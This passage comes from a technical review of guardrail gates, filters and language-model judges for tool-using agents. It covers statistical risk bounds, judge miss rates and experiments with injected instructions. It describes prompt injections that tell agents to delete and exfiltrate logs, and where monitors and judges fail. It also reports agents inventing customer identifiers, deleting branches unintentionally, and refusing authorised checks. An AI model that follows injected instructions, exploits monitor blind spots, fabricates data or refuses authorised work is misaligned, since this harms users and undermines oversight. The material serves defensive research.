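The first tests used a 7 × 7 grid where the true probabilities were known. The agent had to cross from one corner to the opposite corner within 16 moves without entering a 3 × 3 block in the middle, and each move had a 16% chance of slipping. Without a filter, the worst controller almost always entered the block. Using logs from 12,000 runs and a risk limit of 10%, the program certified that the risk with the filter was at most 7.2%. The exact worst-case risk was 0.9%, and a controller designed to maximize its chance of entering the block did so in 1.0% of 40,000 runs.

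Baheri and Wei then repeated the process with 100 separate datasets of 2,500 runs each and another 100 of 12,000 runs each. In all 200 cases, the true worst-case risk stayed below both the certified bound and the 10% limit:

| Logged runs | Average certified risk | Average true worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 7.6% | 0.2% |
| 12,000 | 7.4% | 0.8% |

The true risk rises with more data because the program can then permit more calls and still meet the limit. The results agree with the theorem, but they don't come close to testing its 95% confidence level because the bound was so far above the true risk. The caution also makes the filter forbid more moves. In the 12,000-run example, it forbade 50.5% of the moves, but could have forbidden only 25.5% if it had been able to use all the logged outcomes instead of the first n₀.

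### Five filters in a file-system sandbox

The second environment was closer to an agent's work. Its tools were `read`, `chmod` (which changes permissions), `write`, `delete`, `send` and HALT. The task was to obtain confirmation and then make a change in a production folder. The agent could do harm by giving itself permission in that folder before confirmation and then writing or deleting, or by deleting something elsewhere and then sending data out. One fact recorded whether a destructive call had already run, because the danger of `send` depended on that.

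The logs came from 4,000 runs of a competent scripted agent that never took either harmful route. Baheri and Wei built five filters from them and averaged the results over 200 repetitions:

| Filter | Certified risk | Risk with a hostile controller | Calls forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid any call seen fewer than 10 times | None given | 0% | 80.2% |
| Bayesian estimate | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Treat the estimated probabilities as exact | 0% | 100% | 0% |
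| Certify only the agent that made the logs | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Baheri and Wei | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |

"Calls forbidden" is the number of state-call pairs, out of 96, that a filter forbids. The competent agent succeeded in 99% of runs with every filter, so testing only that agent would not have distinguished the filters.

The third filter failed because it assigned zero probability to the harmful routes, which it had no observations of. The fourth was correct for the scripted agent but gave no information about other agents. ProbGuard's forecasts have the same limitation. Forbidding every rare call is safe but would block most of what a different agent might legitimately try.

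The certified risk of 0% probably comes more from the lists of possible outcomes than from the counts. If harm is listed as a possible outcome, a β of 0.057 allows a risk of 2.8% per call even when harm never occurs in 4,000 uses. A bound this close to zero suggests that, once the program had forbidden a few calls, the lists left almost no route from the remaining calls to harm.

### Seven controllers and 1,050 runs

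Baheri and Wei next put language models behind the filter they had built from the scripted agent's logs. They used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each at two levels of output randomness. With the scripted agent, this made seven controllers, each run 150 times. In 39 of the 150 runs, the first file the agent read contained an injected instruction to delete the production logs and email them out.

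When the filter blocked a call, it asked the model for another one, and it called HALT after the fourth refusal in a row. Five of the controllers gave these results, with the models at the less random setting:

| Controller | Unsafe, no filter | Unsafe, filter | Success, no filter | Success, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
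| Qwen2.5 3B | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

The fifth, the 7B model at the more random setting, performed much as it did at the less random one. Across all seven controllers, none of the 1,050 filtered runs ended in harm. So, with 95% confidence, each controller's unsafe rate is at most 2% and their average is at most 0.29%.

The 7B model did harm only when attacked. Without the filter, the injected instruction worked in 31 of the 39 attacked runs. With the filter, the model still tried to follow the instruction in all 39. The filter blocked the 39 deletions and no other calls, and the success rate didn't change.

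Letting the 3B model try again after a blocked call raised its success rate from 3.3% to 38.7%. The model tended to change the permissions before it had confirmation, but when the filter blocked that call and requested another, the model often went back and got the confirmation. If the filter had called HALT at the first refusal, those runs would have ended there. The 1.5B model always began with the same forbidden call and never recovered, so the filter kept it safe but didn't help it complete the task.

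These were small models from 2024, and each reply was only the name of one of six tools. They couldn't choose a path, a recipient or a command, and many of the dangers of real agents come from those choices. The researchers also designed both the sandbox and the facts, so the absence of harm mainly confirms that the filter provides the theorem's guarantee when the assumptions hold. The theorem would still hold for a stronger model, but that model would be more likely to find a route to harm that the facts don't describe.

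### Forgotten history and missing outcomes

Baheri and Wei used the logs to test the first assumption, that the facts capture all the relevant history. For each state and call, they checked whether the next state also depended on the previous state. In the sandbox, none of the 15 rows with enough data showed such a dependence. When they removed the fact recording confirmation, four of seven rows did, so the test can detect a serious omission.

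The test can't detect small omissions, which still matter. If forgotten history can change the outcome probabilities by a total of η, measured in the same way as β, the bound for a task of T calls rises by up to Tη/2. For ten calls and a risk limit of 5%, an η of 0.01 could use up the whole limit. The test cannot confirm that η is below 0.01, because the sandbox estimate was 0.08 and shuffled data often gave values nearly as high as 0.20 by chance. It also misses anything that happened before the previous state. Baheri and Wei state that the test can refute a set of facts but never certify one. If an engineer adds a fact because of the test, the final certificate should use fresh logs.

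The lists of possible outcomes must be complete, as a shield's abstraction must be, and no one can confirm this from the logs. If the lists omit the possibility that deleting a folder also deletes files on a linked drive, the program may certify a risk of zero for a call that destroys those files.

Adding harmless outcomes to a list raises β only slightly. In the earlier example, going from two outcomes to ten raises it from 0.057 to 0.079. Adding harm to every call's list as a precaution raises the risk bound far more. Even if none of the logged calls caused harm, the bound for ten calls would be about 25% with 4,000 uses per row. To bring it below 5%, each row would need about 122,000 logged uses. Few companies have that many for every combination of state and call, so engineers have to show from the design of most tools that they can't cause the harm in question, and use statistics only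 for the few that can.

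## Imperfect judges and agents that react to being blocked

Baheri and Wei's filter uses facts that a program can check, such as whether a destructive call has already run. The office assistant's rule against emailing personal data to unapproved recipients also requires a judge, usually a language model, which will sometimes be wrong about whether a line such as "see you at the clinic on Tuesday" counts as personal data. Blocking a call changes what the agent does next, so the judge's error rates alone aren't enough to predict the gate's effect.

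### Misses and false blocks

Suppose the judge gives each proposed email a risk score s from 0 to 1, and the gate blocks the email if s ≥ θ. Two numbers describe its errors:

miss rate β = probability that the gate allows an email, given that it violates the policy
false-block rate α = probability that the gate blocks an email, given that it complies

Lowering θ reduces misses and increases false blocks. For example, suppose the judge gives only three scores:

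| Score | Share of violating emails | Share of compliant emails |
|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 5% |
| Medium | 20% | 15% |
| Low | 10% | 80% |

If the gate blocks only emails with high scores, it misses 30% of violations and wrongly blocks 5% of compliant emails. If it also blocks medium scores, the rates are 10% and 20%. Blocking a random half of the medium scores gives rates in between, 20% and 12.5%. To reduce misses to 5%, the gate has to block all the medium scores and a random half of the low ones, which raises false blocks to 60%.

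No rule that uses only these scores can do better. The best rule first blocks the score that is most common among violations relative to compliant emails, because blocking it catches the most violations per false block. This ratio is 14 for high scores, 1.3 for medium and 0.125 for low. The result is the Neyman-Pearson lemma from statistics, which Ray applies to gates. More information, such as the conversation before the email, can't make the best possible rule worse, but it can make a particular judge worse because a language model may use the extra text badly.

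A designer can also use two judges and block an email if either flags it. If each has a miss rate and a false-block rate of 10%, the pair misses between 0% and 10% of violations and wrongly blocks between 10% and 20% of compliant emails. The figures depend on how often the judges err on the same emails.

Claude Code's Auto Mode, which Sistla and colleagues compared with Tether, has to make this trade-off in everyday use. Anthropic wants it to catch actions the user didn't intend, such as when a model once misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository. According to gu-log's (2026) summary of Anthropic's tests, the classifier's first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls. A second stage cut this to 0.4%, but misses on 52 real cases of overeager behaviour rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to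 30%. The classifier now checks tool calls by default on several subscription plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

### How misses add up over a task

Like the risks of the payment holds, misses add up over a task. If all H calls violate the policy and the judge misses each one independently with probability β, the chance of at least one miss is

1 − (1 − β)ᴴ.

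For 20 calls and a miss rate of 1%, this is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Keeping the risk at 5% would require a judge that misses only about one violation in 390. Most agents are less persistent. If each call has a 10% chance of being a violation, the risk over 20 calls at the 1% miss rate falls to about 2%.

Real misses, like the bank's refusals, are often not independent. If the judge doesn't recognise a certain format of patient number as personal data, it will miss every email that contains one. In the extreme case, the judge misses either all 20 emails or none, so the chance of at least one miss stays at 1%, but all 20 emails leak when it happens. Whatever the dependence, the chance of at least one miss is never more than Hβ, here 20%.

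### Choosing a threshold from examples

The designer usually has some labelled examples instead of a table of probabilities. Ray uses *conformal calibration*, which needs only examples of violations. To keep the risk over H calls at or below δ, the designer scores n known violations, sorts the scores from lowest to highest and sets θ to the k-th lowest, where

k = ⌊(n + 1)δ/H⌋.

This works because a new violation of the same kind is equally likely to fall at any of the n + 1 positions among the old ones. The chance that it scores below the k-th lowest is therefore at most k/(n + 1), which is at most δ/H. With 99 examples, one call and a 5% target, k is 5, so the gate blocks every email that scores at least as high as the fifth-lowest violation. The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of examples, so an unlucky set can give a threshold that misses violations more often than the target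 rate.

If k is zero, there are too few examples to set a threshold and the gate blocks everything. A 5% target needs at least 19 violations for a single call and 399 for a task of 20 calls. The designer can avoid needing 399 by calibrating on whole tasks, using the lowest-scoring violation in each. Then 19 recorded tasks are enough, but they have to be representative of future tasks from beginning to end.

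Manipulated input can raise a judge's miss rate, so a threshold calibrated on ordinary violations may not hold against an attacker.

### Ray's tests of 23 judges

Ray gave 23 judges the same 132 items from AgentDojo (97 user requests and 35 attacker goals). The judges ranged from small open models to commercial ones and included a dedicated guard model. Most rated each item from 0 to 100 for how likely it was to violate a policy.

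Depending on the judge, a randomly chosen attacker's goal scored higher than a randomly chosen user's request 66% to 86% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Larger models weren't consistently better. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Ray found no judge significantly better than Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small model that scored 81%. The test was too small to show that the judges were equally good.

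For calibration, Ray repeatedly split the items in half, set the threshold on one half and tested it on the other. With a 5% risk target, every judge had to block everything because there were too few examples. Half of the 35 violations is 17 or 18, and (18 + 1) × 0.05 is less than one, so k is zero and even a perfect judge would have had to block everything.

The 10% target is more informative. Gemma 2 9B missed 1.0% of violations but blocked 78% of the users' requests. Part of this high block rate again comes from the small sample, since k is 1 and the lowest-scoring violation sets the threshold. On a separate set of 60 hand-labelled tool calls, a 7-billion-parameter judge met the same target with a 6.4% miss rate and a 3% false-block rate.

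The AgentDojo items are also hard to judge because they are bare instructions, not tool calls with their context. An instruction to send someone a file may be harmless if it comes from the user and an attack if it comes from a web page, and a judge can't determine which from the text alone. Ray tested this with 123 pairs in which the call and instruction stayed the same and only the instruction's source changed, from the user to a tool's output. A 7B judge gave the unauthorised version a higher score in 116 pairs. A 3B judge did so in 15 and scored both versions equally in the other 108, while a 0.5B judge scored them equally in every pair. A judge therefore needs to be given the source of an instruction and be capable of using that information.

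A judge's error rates also depend on the kind of violation. The content classifier Llama Guard 3 missed 15% of the violations among the 60 hand-labelled calls and 46% of those from AgentDojo. Its false-block rate was about 10% on both sets. Its training covers categories of harmful text, and a request to change a payment address may contain no such text.

### Why logs of an unguarded agent are not enough

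Ray proves that a company can't, in general, work out what a gate would have done by running its agent without one and scoring the recorded calls, because the logs don't record how the agent responds to being blocked.

Suppose assistants A and B each propose an email that has a 50% chance of containing personal data, and the judge gives every email the same score. If the email goes out, either assistant's next call is harmless. If the gate blocks it, A still makes a harmless call next, but B proposes another email with the same 50% chance of containing personal data. To prevent every violation, the gate has to block one email from A and two from B, so it blocks an average of 0.5 compliant emails for A and 1 for B. Without a gate, both assistants produce the same logs, so no analysis of those logs can determine how many compliant emails the gate would block on average.

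In experiments, agents have reacted to refusals in different ways. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) asked agents to check the free disk space on a server that displayed a notice telling them to stay out. Some Claude Code agents stopped even when their instructions said that the owner had authorised the check, because they gave the notice more weight. Anand and colleagues instead saw agents repeat a blocked call until they ran out of calls. Their DynaGuard baseline made this worse because its judge received only the calls that had run, so it gave the same explanation for each refusal.

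Some systems try to influence how the agent reacts to being blocked. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), the agent receives the guardrail's objection and must either refuse the task or propose a new call, which the guardrail checks again. *OSGuard* (2026) also returns an explanation and allows a fixed number of retries. It tests the same guardrail on single recorded actions and in live tasks, and only the live tasks can show how the agent reacts.

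The agent's retries can also provide information to a gate. In a small model that Ray solves exactly, 40% of first proposals get a high score, and 80% of those are violations. The rest get a low score, and 20% of those are violations. If the gate blocks a proposal, the agent makes a second one, which gets the same score whatever the first one scored. But the second proposal is a violation 60% of the time after a high-scoring first proposal and only 2% of the time after a low-scoring one.

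With the risk limited to 5%, a gate that stores the first score blocks an average of 0.55 compliant proposals per task. A gate that uses only the current score and the step number blocks 0.86, and one with a single fixed threshold blocks 1.14. The gate should therefore record its refusals and be stricter with a retry that follows a suspicious call, even if the new call looks harmless by itself.

### Ray's 949 live episodes

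Ray then put judges into running agents. An agent based on Qwen2.5 7B worked through AgentDojo tasks under attack. The gate scored each proposed call and dropped those at or above its threshold. Each condition had 949 episodes:

| Gate | Successful attacks | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 (4.7%) | 0% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, θ = 0.7 | 30 (3.2%) | 12% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, θ = 0.5 | 4 (0.4%) | 78% | 18.0% |

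The 3B gate stopped most attacks, but mainly because it stopped most calls. The drawback is clearest in the 560 office episodes, where no attack succeeded even without a gate. The 3B gate still blocked 85% of calls there and reduced the completion rate from 26.4% to 16.3%. The 7B gate's overall effect on attacks was too small to rule out chance. Since the two gates used different thresholds as well as different models, the results don't show that a smaller judge is safer.

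Doing well on the 132 static items didn't guarantee success here either. Ray ran Gemma 2 9B as the gate on the banking and Slack tasks at three thresholds, and none significantly reduced successful attacks. On the banking tasks, the strictest threshold blocked 35% of calls and lowered the completion rate from 41% to 33%, but successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9 out of 144.

To see how blocking changed individual episodes, Ray took the 389 episodes from the three task groups where attacks could succeed and reran them with and without each gate. In 34 episodes, the attack succeeded only without the 3B gate, and in five it succeeded only with it. For the 7B gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that blocking one call can lead the agent into a different attack. That is plausible, but some of these cases may be random variation. Between the original run and the rerun of these episodes,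 the number of successful attacks fell from 45 to 38 without a gate and rose from 4 to 9 with the 3B gate.

### The cost of a language-model verifier

Two studies of customer-service agents seem to disagree about whether checking tool calls lowers task success. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested language-model verifiers on τ-bench, the benchmark used in the Agent-C tests. They ran two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, three times on every task under each of three designs, for a total of 2,970 episodes.

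In the simplest design, the model called tools directly. In the most heavily guarded one, the same model also acted as a planner that chose the next step and a verifier that checked each action against safety rules. The agent could revise a rejected action, but after three rejections in one turn, the last proposal went through anyway. This happened in fewer than 1.5% of the episodes with a verifier, but it means the verifier was not a sound gate.

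Sah and colleagues counted a success as safe only if the agent completed the task without a single violation:

| Model and tasks | Success, direct | Success, verifier | Safe success, direct | Safe success, verifier | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.8 times |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 2.6 times |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% | 2.2 times |
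| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.0 times |

Overall success hardly changed, although the paper's subtitle refers to trade-offs between safety and success. It fell noticeably in only one of the four cases, by 3.4 percentage points, which is within the variation between runs. The measurable drawback was extra computation, some of it from the planner, which a gate doesn't need.

Sah and colleagues also emphasise that agents rarely recovered after a rejection. For GPT-OSS-20B, about one in five episodes with an intervention succeeded. But these agents rarely succeeded even without a rejection. Across the episodes with a verifier, 18.7% of those with only verifier rejections succeeded, compared with 21.3% of those with no rejections or tool errors. Only 7.7% of episodes with both rejections and tool errors succeeded.

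The verifier did worst on safe success. The most common violation was an invented identifier, which appeared in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail episodes. In one, a customer declined to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The tool accepted this, and the benchmark counted the task as a success. The verifier could do little about such calls because it was prompted to approve every tool that searches for data. Sah and colleagues report that it intercepted 94.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's non-compliant retail proposals. This is hard to reconcile with the number of invented identifiers unless the 94.1% figure excludes most of them.

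One proposed gate checks whether each identifier came from an earlier tool result. A program can do this without a judge, though it would also have to accept identifiers that the customer supplied.

### Four checks that raised task success

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) used ordinary program code instead of a verifier. They studied the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, where tools can make changes that the airline's policy forbids. For example, the cancellation tool will cancel any existing reservation, even a non-refundable one. For an agent running on GPT-4o mini, 78% of failures left the database in the wrong state without any tool reporting an error.

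Before each change, four gates read the database and checked the proposed call. They covered eligibility for cancellation, baggage allowances, changes to the number of passengers, and whether the agent had read a record before editing it. When a gate blocked a call, the agent received the reason and could try again.

Across 250 runs, the gates raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. In 750 new runs of the same tasks, the rate rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, and the share of tasks it completed in all five runs rose from 8% to 26%. Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. With the stronger GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues didn't repeat that test.

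The gates themselves varied in quality. Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked call with the benchmark's reference solution:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility for cancellation | 161 | 161 |
| Read before editing | 90 | 70 |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 |

The baggage gate was wrong 95% of the time, although it was ordinary deterministic code. Using such code removes the randomness of a judge but not the mistakes of the person who wrote the rule. Reddy and colleagues attribute almost all of the gain to the cancellation gate. The evidence for this is mixed, because removing that gate from a set of five lowered success by only 2 points, but removing any of the others didn't lower it at all.

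The cancellation gate helped most in a task where the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. With the gates, the agent handled this correctly in all 16 runs, compared with at most one in 16 without them, because the gate relied on the database rather than the customer's story. In another task, a gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed the task all five times.

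### When blocking a violation helps the task

The results differ largely because of what happens when a violation goes through. Let f be the share of runs in which the gate blocks a violation, r the success rate after the block, and v the success rate if the violation had gone through. Leaving false blocks aside, the gate changes the overall success rate by

f(r − v).

In the airline tests by Reddy and colleagues, a forbidden cancellation left the database wrong, so v was close to zero and every recovery was a gain. In the tests by Sah and colleagues, v was much higher. Nearly all of GPT-OSS-20B's successes included a violation, and inventing a customer could help the agent finish the task. Blocking such a call improves task success only if the agent is more likely to succeed by following the rules than by breaking them.

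Reddy and colleagues also found a case where gates offered little benefit. The retail tools of τ²-bench already refuse many forbidden changes and return an error, so the agent can correct itself. On eight retail tasks, the success rate was 62.5% without gates and 57.8% with them. The difference could be chance, but a bug in one gate also blocked corrected calls that the tool would have accepted.

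In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) report a result between those of the other two studies. Their gate checks calls against rules written in Lean, and they tested it with five Qwen models on the airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench. Unguarded agents succeeded in 72.7% of runs. The rate fell to 68.9% with a gate that reported only that a call had not run, and to 70.9% with one that also gave the broken rule and a hint. The explanations raised the number of recovered blocked actions from 34 to 48, but the largest model did worse with them. Without a gate, the agents made forbidden changes in at least 28 episodes across all five models, so f was small and there was little to gain.

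This comparison is also relevant to the results of Reddy and colleagues, whose gates always gave a reason. They acknowledge that some of the improvement may have come from the explanation rather than the block.

A strict policy can prevent far more harmless tasks from succeeding than any error in checking it. In a second test, Sankar and colleagues let agents read the customer's records but not change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Even a perfect judge would have blocked the changes that some tasks required, because the policy forbade them.
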